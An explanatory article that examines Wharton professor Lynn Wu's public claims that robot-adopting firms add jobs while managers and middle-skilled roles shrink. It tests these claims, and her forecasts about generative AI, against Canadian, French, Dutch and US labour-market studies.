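# Lynn Wu's public views on AI, jobs and management

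## Who is Lynn Wu, and what is her claim that robots create jobs based on?

Lynn Wu is an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She studies what happens inside companies when they adopt robots, data analytics or artificial intelligence (AI). According to her CV on Wharton's website, she earned bachelor's degrees in finance and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then a master's in computer science and, in 2011, a doctorate in management science. Her doctoral adviser was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who works on information technology and productivity. She joined Wharton in 2012, became an associate professor in 2020, and was an academic fellow at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2023–24.

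Since 2020 Wu has told interviewers that companies which buy robots end up employing more people. Jobs do disappear, she says, but at the rivals that did not buy any. Economists call the two groups adopters and non-adopters. Her main public appearances, on this subject and on AI more widely, are:

- November 6, 2020: *Resoundingly Human*, a podcast of INFORMS (2020), the professional association for operations research, on robots and employment.
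- June 2021 at the latest: an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, on her robot study. Her CV dates the World Economic Forum's republication to June 24, 2021.
- May 2023: *Ripple Effect*, a Knowledge at Wharton podcast with the host Dan Loney, on robots, ChatGPT and careers.
- November 2023: *AI in Focus*, a Knowledge at Wharton series, with the Wharton statistician Eric Bradlow, on automation and productivity.
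- June 2024: Wharton@Work, the school's newsletter for executives, on AI in firms.
- January 2025: Wharton Business Daily, on AI's growth in 2024 and the year ahead.
- June 2025: ABC News, on AI and jobs.
- December 2025: a Knowledge at Wharton podcast on the AI investment bubble.
- April 2026: a Knowledge at Wharton podcast on AI and blue-collar work, still the newest entry on the magazine's page about her in August 2026.

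### The Canadian data

Wu's claim about robots and jobs rests on one study. She told Loney that she began it because the press was full of predictions of mass unemployment and politicians were already proposing a robot tax (a tax on firms that automate), while the evidence covered only whole industries and countries. She objected that "countries and industries do not adopt robots", since firms make that decision. If employment in an industry falls after robots arrive, the industry total doesn't show whether the firms that adopted them dismissed people or their competitors did.

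*The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) tries to separate the two using data that follow individual firms. Jay Dixon is an economist at Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, and Bryan Hong is a management professor at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. The detailed figures below come from the working version, which the agency released under Dixon's name in November 2020.

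The study can use import records to track robots because Canada makes almost no robot hardware. Dixon (2020) explains in *The Employment Consequences of Robots* that customs records from 1996 to 2017 give industrial robots their own product code and identify the importing business by its tax number. Dixon looked up the transactions behind 95% of the import value by hand and traced well over half of the total to members of robotics industry associations, which suggests that the code mostly covers real robots.

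Wu's statement to Bradlow that the data capture "every single robot" is too strong. Statistics Canada's *The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020) counts 3,085 businesses that imported robot hardware, of which only a little over half seem to use it in production. Many of the rest are wholesalers and installers, which the researchers removed. A factory that bought its robot from a Canadian dealer therefore looks like a non-adopter. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers dropped every firm in a postal area that received shipments from robot dealers. A draft *Appendix* to the study reports that the estimate for total employment did not change.

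The researchers then linked the import records to tax files and a government survey. The tax files gave total employment for 168,729 firms with at least ten employees, from 2000 to 2015. The survey covered 3,981 workplaces from 2001 to 2006 and included details missing from the tax files: how many managers each workplace had, how skilled the other staff were, and how many people joined and left.

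Knowledge at Wharton described the study as covering five years of data, while Wu told Bradlow that it covered about 20, probably because the survey and the import records span different periods. The import records span about two decades, but the findings on managers and skill levels come from the survey, which ended in 2006, so they describe Canadian workplaces long before generative AI.

### What the researchers measured

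The basic estimate compares each firm with itself over time. In simplified form the equation is

ln(employees) = β × ln(robot capital) + other traits + firm effect + year effect

where "robot capital" is the value of the robots a firm has imported, each with an assumed working life of 12 years. The firm effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a company, such as good management, and the year effect absorbs whatever happened to all companies at once, such as a recession. The number of interest is β. In the full sample Dixon gives it as 0.007. In a matched sample, which pairs adopters with non-adopters from the same industry, province and year and of similar size, age, pay and capital, it is 0.015: 1% more robot capital goes with 0.015% more employees.

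These figures are hard to picture, so the table converts them into the change that goes with a doubling of a firm's robot capital. The first row uses the tax files, and the rest use the survey.

| | All firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total employees | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Managers | −5.4% | −4.9% |
| Non-managers | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| Low-skilled workers | +4.3% | +1.5% |
| Middle-skilled workers | −5.8% | −2.1% |
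| High-skilled workers | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Non-managers hired | +3.1% | +2.0% |
| Non-managers leaving | +2.6% | +1.3% |

Wu and Dixon describe the skill groups differently. Wu told Loney that middle-skilled workers are people with high school or associate degrees. In Dixon's version, jobs that require only a high school degree count as low-skilled, and the middle group begins with trade or vocational qualifications. A warehouse worker with only a high school degree is therefore in the losing group by Wu's description but in the growing group by the study's.

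The gains in total employment look tiny because doubling the number of robots is a small step for a firm that owns one, smaller than going from none to some. On an index set to 1.00 in a firm's first year in the data, employment at firms that adopted robots was 1.06 in the year before their first robot, 1.17 in the year it arrived and 1.21 five years later. Statistics Canada calls this an increase of almost 20%. Measured from the year before adoption, the rise is 14 to 16%, closer to what BNN Bloomberg reported when the research came out, which was that adopters' workforces were 15% larger than those of other companies in the same industry.

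Staff turnover also rose at firms that adopted robots. They hired more non-managers and lost more of them, though hiring exceeded departures. The survey figures don't clearly support Wu's remark to Bradlow that adopters "did not lay off more people", because they count departures of every kind, and departures rose. Among managers, hiring fell and departures rose. Wu attributes this partly to machines taking over monitoring, but mainly to the changed mix of workers left to manage.

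### Adopters and non-adopters

Wu attributes the result to competition. Robots make a firm more productive, so it can offer better or cheaper goods and sell more. To fill the extra orders, it hires more people for the tasks that robots cannot do. Its rivals have the same costs as before but fewer customers, so they lay people off.

The Canadian study supports the first half of this. Productivity and employment both rose with robot investment. On the second half, Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that "any employment loss in our data we found came from the non-adopting firms", and she said the same of any displacement of labor on the INFORMS podcast, in *Robots on the job* (2020). But Dixon's working version has no estimate of what happened to adopters' competitors. It mentions their losses only as a possibility, in a passage on why industry data can mislead, and the abstract of the published article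 does not mention them.

Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the table above, which shows that employment of managers and middle-skilled workers fell *inside* the firms that adopted robots. Her claim can be true only of total headcount.

An invented example shows how much the missing half matters. Two chair makers, Ash and Birch, each employ 100 people who make 10 chairs a week apiece, so each firm sells 1,000 a week. Ash buys robots, and its weekly output per worker rises to 12.5 chairs. It cuts its prices, and its sales rise to 1,500 chairs a week, for which it needs 120 people.

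Whether the two firms together now employ more people depends on how many of Ash's 500 extra sales came from Birch. If only 100 did, and cheap chairs attracted 400 new buyers, Birch sells 900 chairs and keeps 90 workers, so the total rises from 200 jobs to 210. If 400 came from Birch, it sells 600 chairs and keeps 60 workers, so the total falls to 180. The total stays at 200 if Birch sells 800 chairs.

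Ash hires 20 people in both cases, so a researcher who followed only Ash could not tell the two cases apart. Comparing Ash with Birch is even more misleading. The gap in employment growth between the two firms is 30 percentage points when jobs are created overall and 60 when they are lost, so robots look better for employment in the case where they destroyed jobs. This problem affects any study that compares adopters with their competitors, including the Canadian one when it matches adopters with non-adopters in the same industry.

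Wu does not deny that industries can lose jobs. She told Loney that her results are consistent with the job losses other economists find across whole industries because firms that don't adopt robots lose market share. That is a fair point about where layoffs happen, but it concedes a lot. If Birch dismisses 40 people because Ash automated, those people lose their jobs because of robots, even though Birch has none.

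### Do growing firms simply buy robots?

Bradlow raised a different difficulty on air. Firms that are about to grow may be the ones that buy robots, and growing firms hire. This is called a selection effect, in which a researcher mistakes a difference that existed before adoption for a result of it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's transcript, Wu called this a very good point and replied that the researchers had looked at the type of people who were laid off. She offered to talk about the statistics, but the conversation moved on.

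The reply does not answer Bradlow's question, which was whether robots caused the rise in *total* employment. At most, it helps with the findings on managers. As the *Appendix* argues, ordinary growth should raise the number of managers and other staff alike, so growth alone is unlikely to explain why the number of managers fell while the number of other staff rose.

The study contains better answers than the one she gave. Employment at future adopters stayed between 1.06 and 1.08 on the index for five years before adoption, so they were not already growing faster than non-adopters. This rules out a long rise in employment before adoption, but not a sudden one that coincided with it. A company that wins a large contract may order robots and hire staff in the same year, and the index jumps in exactly the year of adoption.

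Another check adds each firm's sales in the three previous years to the equation. The researchers describe the results as similar, and the estimate for total employment remains statistically significant, but it falls by more than half, from 0.007 to 0.003. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller sample, since the check could use only about half of the observations, and some is probably due to selection.

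The most ambitious check uses an instrumental variable, a factor that pushes firms toward robots without affecting their hiring in any other way. According to Dixon, the researchers took the share of each industry's workers who in 1995 held jobs that needed high manual dexterity and little verbal ability, and multiplied it by the inverse of the median robot price in each year. As robots get cheaper, industries with more of this work should buy more of them, regardless of any one company's prospects. The estimate was 0.015, the same as in the matched sample. However, the instrument varies only by industry and year, and this version of the equation leaves out the firm effect, so the estimate would also include anything else that changed hiring in manual industries while robot prices were falling.

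French evidence supports the objection. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, which uses the same kind of measure on French data for 1994 to 2013, attributes the link between robots and hiring to demand. When orders grow, firms buy robots and hire people at the same time. When an outside push other than demand leads firms to automate, robots displace workers. If the same is true in Canada, firms that adopted robots would have hired people anyway, and perhaps more of them without the robots.

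The wording of the published abstract reflects this uncertainty, with robot investments only "associated with" higher employment, though the working version's conclusion includes one statement that robots "lead to" more non-managerial staff. Wu mostly drops this caution in interviews. She told Loney that robots did not replace human workers, and told Bradlow that adopters hire because robots have made them more productive. Both are causal claims, and the evidence for them is suggestive at best.

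### Robots and jobs in other countries

Several teams have estimated effects that the Canadian study leaves out, and their findings on competitors support Wu. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied French manufacturing from 2010 to 2015. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) reports that, in their study, hours worked at firms that adopted robots rose by 10.9%, and wages there rose modestly. But a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment across the industry. As in the bad version of the Ash and Birch example, adopters hired, but their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters added.

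Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka also found that Spanish firms that adopted robots gained jobs while their competitors lost them. They found selection too, meaning that the adopters already differed from other firms. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), which reviews this literature, reports that adopters are typically more productive than other firms to begin with and often on a different trajectory, and cites the Spanish study as one of two examples.

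Research on regions avoids the Ash-and-Birch problem within each region because it counts everyone who works there. Acemoglu and Restrepo found lower employment and wages in the US local labor markets most exposed to robots, with the worst effects on low- and middle-skilled workers. Dixon gives their estimate as roughly six people replaced by each robot. In Germany, manufacturing jobs also fell, but by less than in the United States, and local job growth outside manufacturing made up for the loss. A firm-level study cannot detect a region's losses or the gains that offset them, since the new jobs may be in a restaurant or a hospital.

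Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a French study that found employment gains even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish one that found no harm to low-skilled workers from advanced equipment. Both studies use broader measures of machinery than robots alone, which may be why their results are less negative than other findings on low-skilled workers.

The most useful recent comparison is a Dutch study by Acemoglu and colleagues. It covers 2009 to 2020 and, like the Canadian study, identifies adopters by their robot imports, but it also follows individual workers. Output at adopters rose by about 15% and employment by 4%, compared with similar non-adopters. Employment fell at competing firms, although wages rose. So far these findings match Wu's account, using newer data and also measuring the effect on competitors.

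The Dutch findings differ from her account of what happens inside adopting firms. She told Bradlow that robots do not displace people directly. In the Netherlands, workers whose tasks a robot could do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, were less likely to stay in employment after their firm adopted robots, and worked fewer hours. Their real wages fell by about 5.4%, while those of their colleagues in other tasks rose by about 3.4%. Part of that gap again reflects selection, this time of workers, because adopting firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. When the researchers compared each worker's pay with what that worker had earned before, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%.

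## Why does she say automation threatens managers and the career ladder?

When Wu and her co-authors first saw that firms with robots had fewer managers, they thought they had made a mistake. She told Bradlow in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that they checked the result several times before they understood it. She gives two explanations.

One reason is that machines now record work as people do it. A warehouse system logs every incoming box, so the firm has a record of what each worker has done without a foreman watching, and software writes the performance reports. Technology can also report what the robots did and what materials they used, and add up the figures for a division or a whole firm, she told Knowledge at Wharton in 2021. Wu says this directly replaces part of what managers used to do and leads to a "slight dip" in managerial work within a year of adoption.

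The other explanation is the shift from middle-skilled workers to low- and high-skilled ones. Low-skilled work, such as packing boxes, is standardized, so one supervisor can oversee more people. High-skilled workers, such as engineers, don't need anyone to check that they arrive on time. Wu says this is why managerial work falls very sharply after two or three years.

Economists call the number of people one manager supervises the span of control. An invented factory shows how a wider span can reduce the number of supervisors while staff grows:

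| | Low-skilled workers | Middle-skilled workers | Total workers | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 60 (one supervisor per 20) | 60 (one per 10) | 120 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Machines record the work | 60 (one per 30) | 60 (one per 10) | 120 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The mix of workers changes | 120 (one per 30) | 20 (one per 10) | 140 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The factory ends up with 20 more workers and a third fewer supervisors. But if it also hires 20 engineers, and a manager who coaches engineers can handle only five, it needs four more managers. That brings the total to ten, more than it started with. The Canadian researchers saw this problem too. They expected each manager to oversee more low-skilled staff, but Dixon calls the effect for high-skilled staff ambiguous.

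### How well do the Canadian data fit?

Wu uses timing to tell the two explanations apart, but in Dixon's figures most of the fall came between 2001 and 2002, rather than after a slight dip. On an index set to 1.00 in 2001, the number of managers at workplaces that adopted robots dropped to 0.69 in 2002, 0.53 in 2003 and 0.50 in 2004, while at other workplaces it was 0.96 in 2004. The index runs by calendar year, so it is a poor guide to what happened one or three years after a particular workplace got its first robot, but Dixon also describes a substantial decrease from the first year of adoption.

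The halving is also based on very few workplaces. Only 48 organizations in the survey adopted robots, according to an earlier draft by Dixon. But a check in that draft is reassuring, because unmeasured differences between workplaces could explain away the fall in managers only if they mattered more than the measured ones.

It is less clear which managers disappeared. Wu talks about foremen, but they are not among the survey's examples of managers, which are company presidents, plant managers, production superintendents and department heads. The change in span of control is also small. A doubling of a firm's robot capital is associated with about 0.24 more subordinates per manager, or roughly one extra person for every four managers.

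There is decent evidence that these firms were not simply trying to save money on managers, although it depends on employers describing their own motives accurately. The survey asked workplaces how important various goals were to their strategy. Robot investment had no clear link to the importance of cutting labor costs, but it was associated with a greater emphasis on quality. The managers who stayed also lost authority, as decisions about training moved down to other employees and decisions about production technology moved up to owners or headquarters. Dixon argues that a firm that had only trimmed surplus managers might instead have given more responsibility to those who remained.

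Wu and Hong returned to the subject in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Robots Will Displace Managers — and Create Other Jobs*, which her CV listed as forthcoming in March 2025. They concede that robots can't yet manage people, but argue that robots let each manager do more. According to a McKinsey survey they cite, managers spend almost a third of their time managing people, and much of that effort goes into working out who contributed what. If two employees work with the same type of robot and one produces more, the difference must come from the employees. The second cause is again changes in other employees' skills. The article refers to "middle managers", a narrower group than the survey counted.

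### The repair facility

Wu's main example of better measurement is a repair facility at a large US electronics company. She described it to Loney in 2023, and she and Hong give a fuller account in *How Robots Can Enhance Performance Management for Humans* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

Workers at the facility had daily repair quotas. Many worked quickly in the morning and more erratically in the afternoon, then rushed to meet their quotas at the end of the day, which caused errors. Managers didn't know how common this "cramming" was, because a repair line's output varied for many reasons.

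The company then brought in robots to help with repairs. The robots didn't tire, so their output was steady, and most of the remaining variation came from people. The robots' errors were consistent and therefore easy to distinguish from human ones, and the robots produced precise data on their own performance. Managers could now see the cramming. They reorganized the work, and error rates at the facility fell.

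Wu and Hong don't name the company or say how large the improvement was. In their example, robots helped managers find a problem, but they don't report that the facility needed fewer managers afterwards.

### Individual performance pay

A firm that can measure each person's work can base pay on it. Dixon and colleagues found that robot investment was associated with more incentive pay based on individual performance. Wu told Bradlow that firms that adopted robots also relied less on team-based pay and promotion. To explain the change, she described two workers who agree to take a coffee break and tell a distant manager that the machine broke down. A worker whose partner is a robot can't make that agreement. She said good workers benefit because their pay depends less on luck and other people's efforts.

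The article with Hong goes further and calls robots "fairer for the people who work at an organization". Wu was more doubtful when she spoke with Bradlow. She said that individual performance pay has many problems of its own and that, although the trend was toward it "at least right now", she didn't know how far it would go.

She didn't list the problems, but her example contains one. The repair workers crammed because they had a daily target. Paying them per repair would give them another reason to rush, unless the firm also measured errors.

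### Which managers does she expect to remain?

Wu expects firms to keep managers who coach people. She said in 2021 that highly skilled staff know their jobs better than their managers do, so a manager is useful to them mainly as an adviser. In Wharton@Work's *Rethinking the Labor Market in the Wake of AI* (2024), she also expected firms to keep people who know their organization or industry well and understand what AI can do, because they are in the best position to decide how to reorganize work around it.

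This is a forecast, and the Canadian data give it little support. Managers in the data lost authority over training, which would be odd if they were turning into coaches. It is also uncertain how many current managers will learn enough about AI. Bradlow told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top leadership experts sound the alarm on the AI doomsday*, that Wharton's research on AI adoption found a "donut hole" in large organizations. Executives were investing heavily and younger staff already used the technology, but middle managers were reluctant. He couldn't tell from the data whether they were actively resisting it.

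### The broken career ladder

The loss of managers matters to Wu mainly because it hurts the workers below them. People accept low pay in entry-level jobs partly because they expect to move up. She calls this an implicit contract. If middle-skilled and supervisory jobs disappear, the next step up is high-skilled work, which requires extensive training. Workers get stuck, and firms can no longer motivate them with the prospect of promotion. She told Wharton@Work that this, rather than displacement itself, is one of the biggest problems with labor, and that generative AI will make it much worse before anyone finds a solution.

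The invented factory had one middle-skilled job for every low-skilled worker before it adopted robots, and one for every six afterwards. The decline in the Canadian survey was much smaller, so Wu exaggerates when she says there is "no middle skill to go to".

Headcounts also can't show whether low-skilled workers ever moved into those jobs. A packer may never have had much chance of becoming a machinist. Employees answered survey questions about promotions, but Dixon used the answers to choose which managers to include in the span-of-control estimate. He didn't test whether promotions became rarer.

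Pinar Yildirim, an economist and marketing professor at Wharton, has studied this directly with three colleagues, using more than 18 million US resumes from 2000 to 2017. Knowledge at Wharton reported in June 2026 that they found workers in areas with more industrial robots became less likely to move into better-paid occupations. Yildirim described a "missing middle rung", with fewer moves from junior roles into supervisory and management positions. Workers with six to 20 years of experience lost the most.

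*Career Values and Labor Market Shocks* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) is the best support so far for Wu's argument because it follows careers instead of counting jobs, but the effect is modest. It estimates that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the value of local careers by about 1.3%. Lower wages account for about three-fifths of that drop and worse career paths for just over a third, so worse career paths alone lowered career value by a little under half a percent. The June article gives the total drop as 1.5%.

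Wu expects demand for college graduates to grow, but her colleagues found that career prospects in areas with more robots fell by similar amounts at every level of education.

Firms may be harmed too. IMD, a business school, describes middle management as a key training ground for future senior executives. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a related problem, in which people learn in junior jobs and earn more later. Automating junior tasks pushes a career's earnings further into the future, which makes the career less attractive to start. Fewer people enter, and the economy later runs short of experienced workers. If the automation saved little money, total output falls in the long run. The model shows only what could happen, and it concerns junior jobs, whereas Wu is worried about middle managers.

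### Did the broken ladder revive unions?

Wu told Loney on Knowledge at Wharton's May 2023 podcast that the broken career ladder was why workers were forming unions "from Amazon warehouses to Starbucks". She said unions would become more of a mainstay in society again if firms didn't rebuild the ladder.

That hasn't happened yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Union Members — 2025* (2026) that 10.0% of US wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union in 2025. The rate was 20.1% in 1983 and 9.9% in 2024, which the BLS's *Union Members — 2024* (2025) describes as little changed from 2023. In the private sector it was 5.9% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026). In leisure and hospitality, the category that includes cafés, it was 3.0%, according to the BLS's *Union membership rate 10.0 percent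 in 2025* (2026).

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, gives a more favorable figure. Its *Union membership rose in 2025—including among federal workers* counts 16.5 million workers represented by a union, 463,000 more than in 2024 and the most in 16 years. But the workforce also grew, so their share rose only from 11.1% to 11.2%.

National rates can't show why workers at two companies organized. Wu offered no evidence that a lack of promotions was the reason, and Starbucks is a strange example because her argument began with industrial robots.

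### Managers since generative AI

Companies have been cutting managers since generative AI spread, but much of this began too early for AI to be the cause. Meta started an "efficiency" drive in 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. The business magazine Success quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objecting to "managers managing managers". The technology publisher O'Reilly attributes the cuts at Meta, Google and Amazon to the growth of management layers during the hiring sprees of 2021 and 2022. Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* (2024) gives the same explanation for tech companies generally.

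The consulting firm Deloitte cites an analysis in which US employers advertised 42% fewer middle-management jobs than before. That figure measures openings rather than the number of managers employed, and Deloitte names pressure to cut costs as a cause alongside AI. Evidence on how many people each manager supervises is weaker still. O'Reilly mentions companies with 50 people reporting to one supervisor, but as an extreme experiment.

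A Harvard study comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It followed 50,032 software developers from 2022 to 2024, half of whom used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) reports that generative AI can flatten a company's hierarchy by relieving managers of some project coordination. This supports Wu's conclusion, though her explanation is about monitoring rather than coordination. The finding does not show whether employers respond by cutting managers or by giving them other work.

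One company's layoffs in 2026 look much like the pattern Wu describes. Fortune (2026) reports that the company cut "measurers", a group that included middle managers, internal auditors and finance staff, and kept engineers and salespeople. The executive who explained the decision said the aim wasn't to reduce headcount and that the company had a record number of open positions. Executives have an obvious reason to present layoffs this way. Lara Abrash, chair of Deloitte's US business, told Lichtenberg that companies have long used reorganizations to cut staff, and that they do so "not because of AI".

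## What does she expect generative AI to do to jobs, and has it happened?

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Wu told Loney on Knowledge at Wharton's podcast that robots were only "the tip of the iceberg". She expected language models to speed up the loss of middle-skilled jobs, because senior people could now use ChatGPT for work they used to give to the "people below" them.

A year later, in June 2024, she was less certain. She told Wharton@Work that generative AI was "too new to know", though she suspected its effect on labor would be similar to that of robots. She expected more demand, and probably higher pay, for people whose work complements AI. She said people who spend most of their time on things AI does well might lose their jobs, but if AI could do 60 to 70% of someone's daily tasks, the employer might keep that person and change the job. These two cases overlap, because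 60% of a job is most of it, so workers can't use her rule to tell which will happen to them.

Counting tasks is a poor guide anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. AI now does some of the work of reading scans, but radiologists also check findings against patients' histories, decide how urgent they are and explain the results. Hospitals are short of them, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

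By June 2025 Wu sounded sure that AI had begun to hurt graduates' job prospects. "The biggest problem is that the career ladder is being broken," she said in ABC News' *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025). She said graduates might have to live with their parents for a while, but in the long run "they'll be fine", because they are "AI natives". Unemployment among recent US graduates had just reached 5.8%, the highest since 2021. Anu Madgavkar of the McKinsey Global Institute told ABC News that the cause was probably the wider economy rather than AI.

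Wu discussed blue-collar jobs in April 2026 on the Wharton Business Daily podcast, in an episode titled *How AI Is Reshaping Blue-Collar Work and Skills*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's one-sentence description, she talked about how AI is changing these jobs and creating new opportunities for human judgment, adaptability and problem-solving.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up.

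Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers put the gap at 19% (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10), up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

This fits Wu's account of senior people using ChatGPT instead of juniors. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did best.

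It is less clear whether AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The drop was only 9 points once the researchers accounted for how many people in each occupation have degrees. The smaller figure could mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

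I find the choice of firms a bigger worry.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance.

French records show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combines administrative data on permanent contracts with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively, so existing employees stayed and fewer jobs opened up for newcomers.

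The French study also compares firms, as Wu's robot research did. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms, so her finding that adopters grow has not clearly carried over to generative AI. In a survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) reports that heavier AI users in manufacturing and services tend to expect faster employment growth. That fits Wu's finding better, but these are expectations, and a selection effect is possible here too.

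Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier analysis by the agency, summarized in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. Youth hiring fell in less exposed French jobs too, but the French and Canadian findings differ on whether AI-exposed jobs did much worse.

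The gloomiest figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford researchers, Burning Glass and RAISE US attribute the shortfall to firms hiring less rather than laying people off. They name AI only as a possible cause, and a departure from an old trend could have many others.

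Their figures seem hard to reconcile with the ADP data, in which even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. This may be partly because the ADP sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than others.

### The middle of the ladder or the bottom?

Wu told Loney that ChatGPT would have "exactly the same effect" as robots. In her robot research, firms hired more low-skilled workers and fewer middle-skilled ones. But the people losing out in the payroll data are young, and many have degrees, which makes them high-skilled by her definition.

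Her own examples had this problem from the start. She said ChatGPT was targeting "middle-skill programming jobs and writers", and cited a paper by OpenAI and Wharton researchers. Programmers and writers usually have degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use exposure ratings that appear to come from the same research. By those ratings, no more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations.

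She was right about who would lose work, then, but she should have described them by seniority rather than schooling. This changes what a broken career ladder means. A packer in an automated warehouse has a job but can't move up, while a graduate whom no law firm will hire can't start a career.

Clerical workers are the example that best supports her original version. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top a French ranking of exposure to generative AI. In the United States, many such jobs don't require a four-year degree. In the ADP data on occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The difference extends to workers as old as 30. Experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

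There is little sign that companies adopting generative AI create low-skilled jobs, which is the other half of the pattern seen with robots. Young people's employment did grow in occupations less exposed to AI, but the data don't link that growth to AI. A warehouse that ships more boxes needs more packers, but it is harder to say what low-skilled work a law firm would add because AI drafts its contracts.

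### Who gains most from AI tools?

Wu's rule of thumb, which Knowledge at Wharton reported in January 2025, is that AI helps most if you are already good at something. Beginners should be careful, she said, because they can't tell when it makes things up.

The opposite happened in customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

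The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. That complicates other advice from Wu, who told Bradlow in November 2023 that workers are safer when they have more knowledge that nobody has written down. In the ADP data, experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on such tacit knowledge, which supports her. But the support agents' knowledge stopped being tacit once a company recorded their conversations.

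*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants, offers some evidence for each side. On tasks within GPT-4's ability, below-average performers improved by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. On a task the researchers had designed to be beyond its ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it, which is the danger Wu warned about.

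Her rule fit the results better in a study of small-business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of them an AI adviser. As a result, strong performers did about 15% better and weak ones about 8% worse. An owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, whereas a support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific customer.

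Experts don't always gain from AI either. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though the early-2025 tools they used are far weaker than today's.

So Wu's rule seems to hold where people must judge the AI's answers, and to fail where the answers are reliable. Even when novices gain the most, that doesn't protect their jobs, because a firm may decide that a senior employee with AI no longer needs an assistant. These experiments would miss this because they measure people who already have work.

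### Her forecasts so far

| Date | Wu's forecast or claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Prompt engineering is an example of new middle-skilled work | The skill spread, but the job title did not |
| November 2023 | Robotics is at least ten years behind AI | Still behind, but probably by less |
| November 2023 | Generative AI's real impact will take a decade or two | Fast adoption, patchy gains |
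| June 2024 | AI can't yet solve problems that have no known output | Wrong where a computer can check the answer |
| January 2025 | AI is "never going to be that cheap" | Wrong for any fixed level of ability |

Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, was a reasonable guess at a new job in 2023. The Wall Street Journal (2025), in *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete*, cited a Microsoft survey that ranked prompt engineering second to last among new roles companies were considering. Models had become better at understanding ordinary requests, and employers expected all staff to know how to use them. Wu's broader point, that new technology creates new tasks, doesn't depend on this example.

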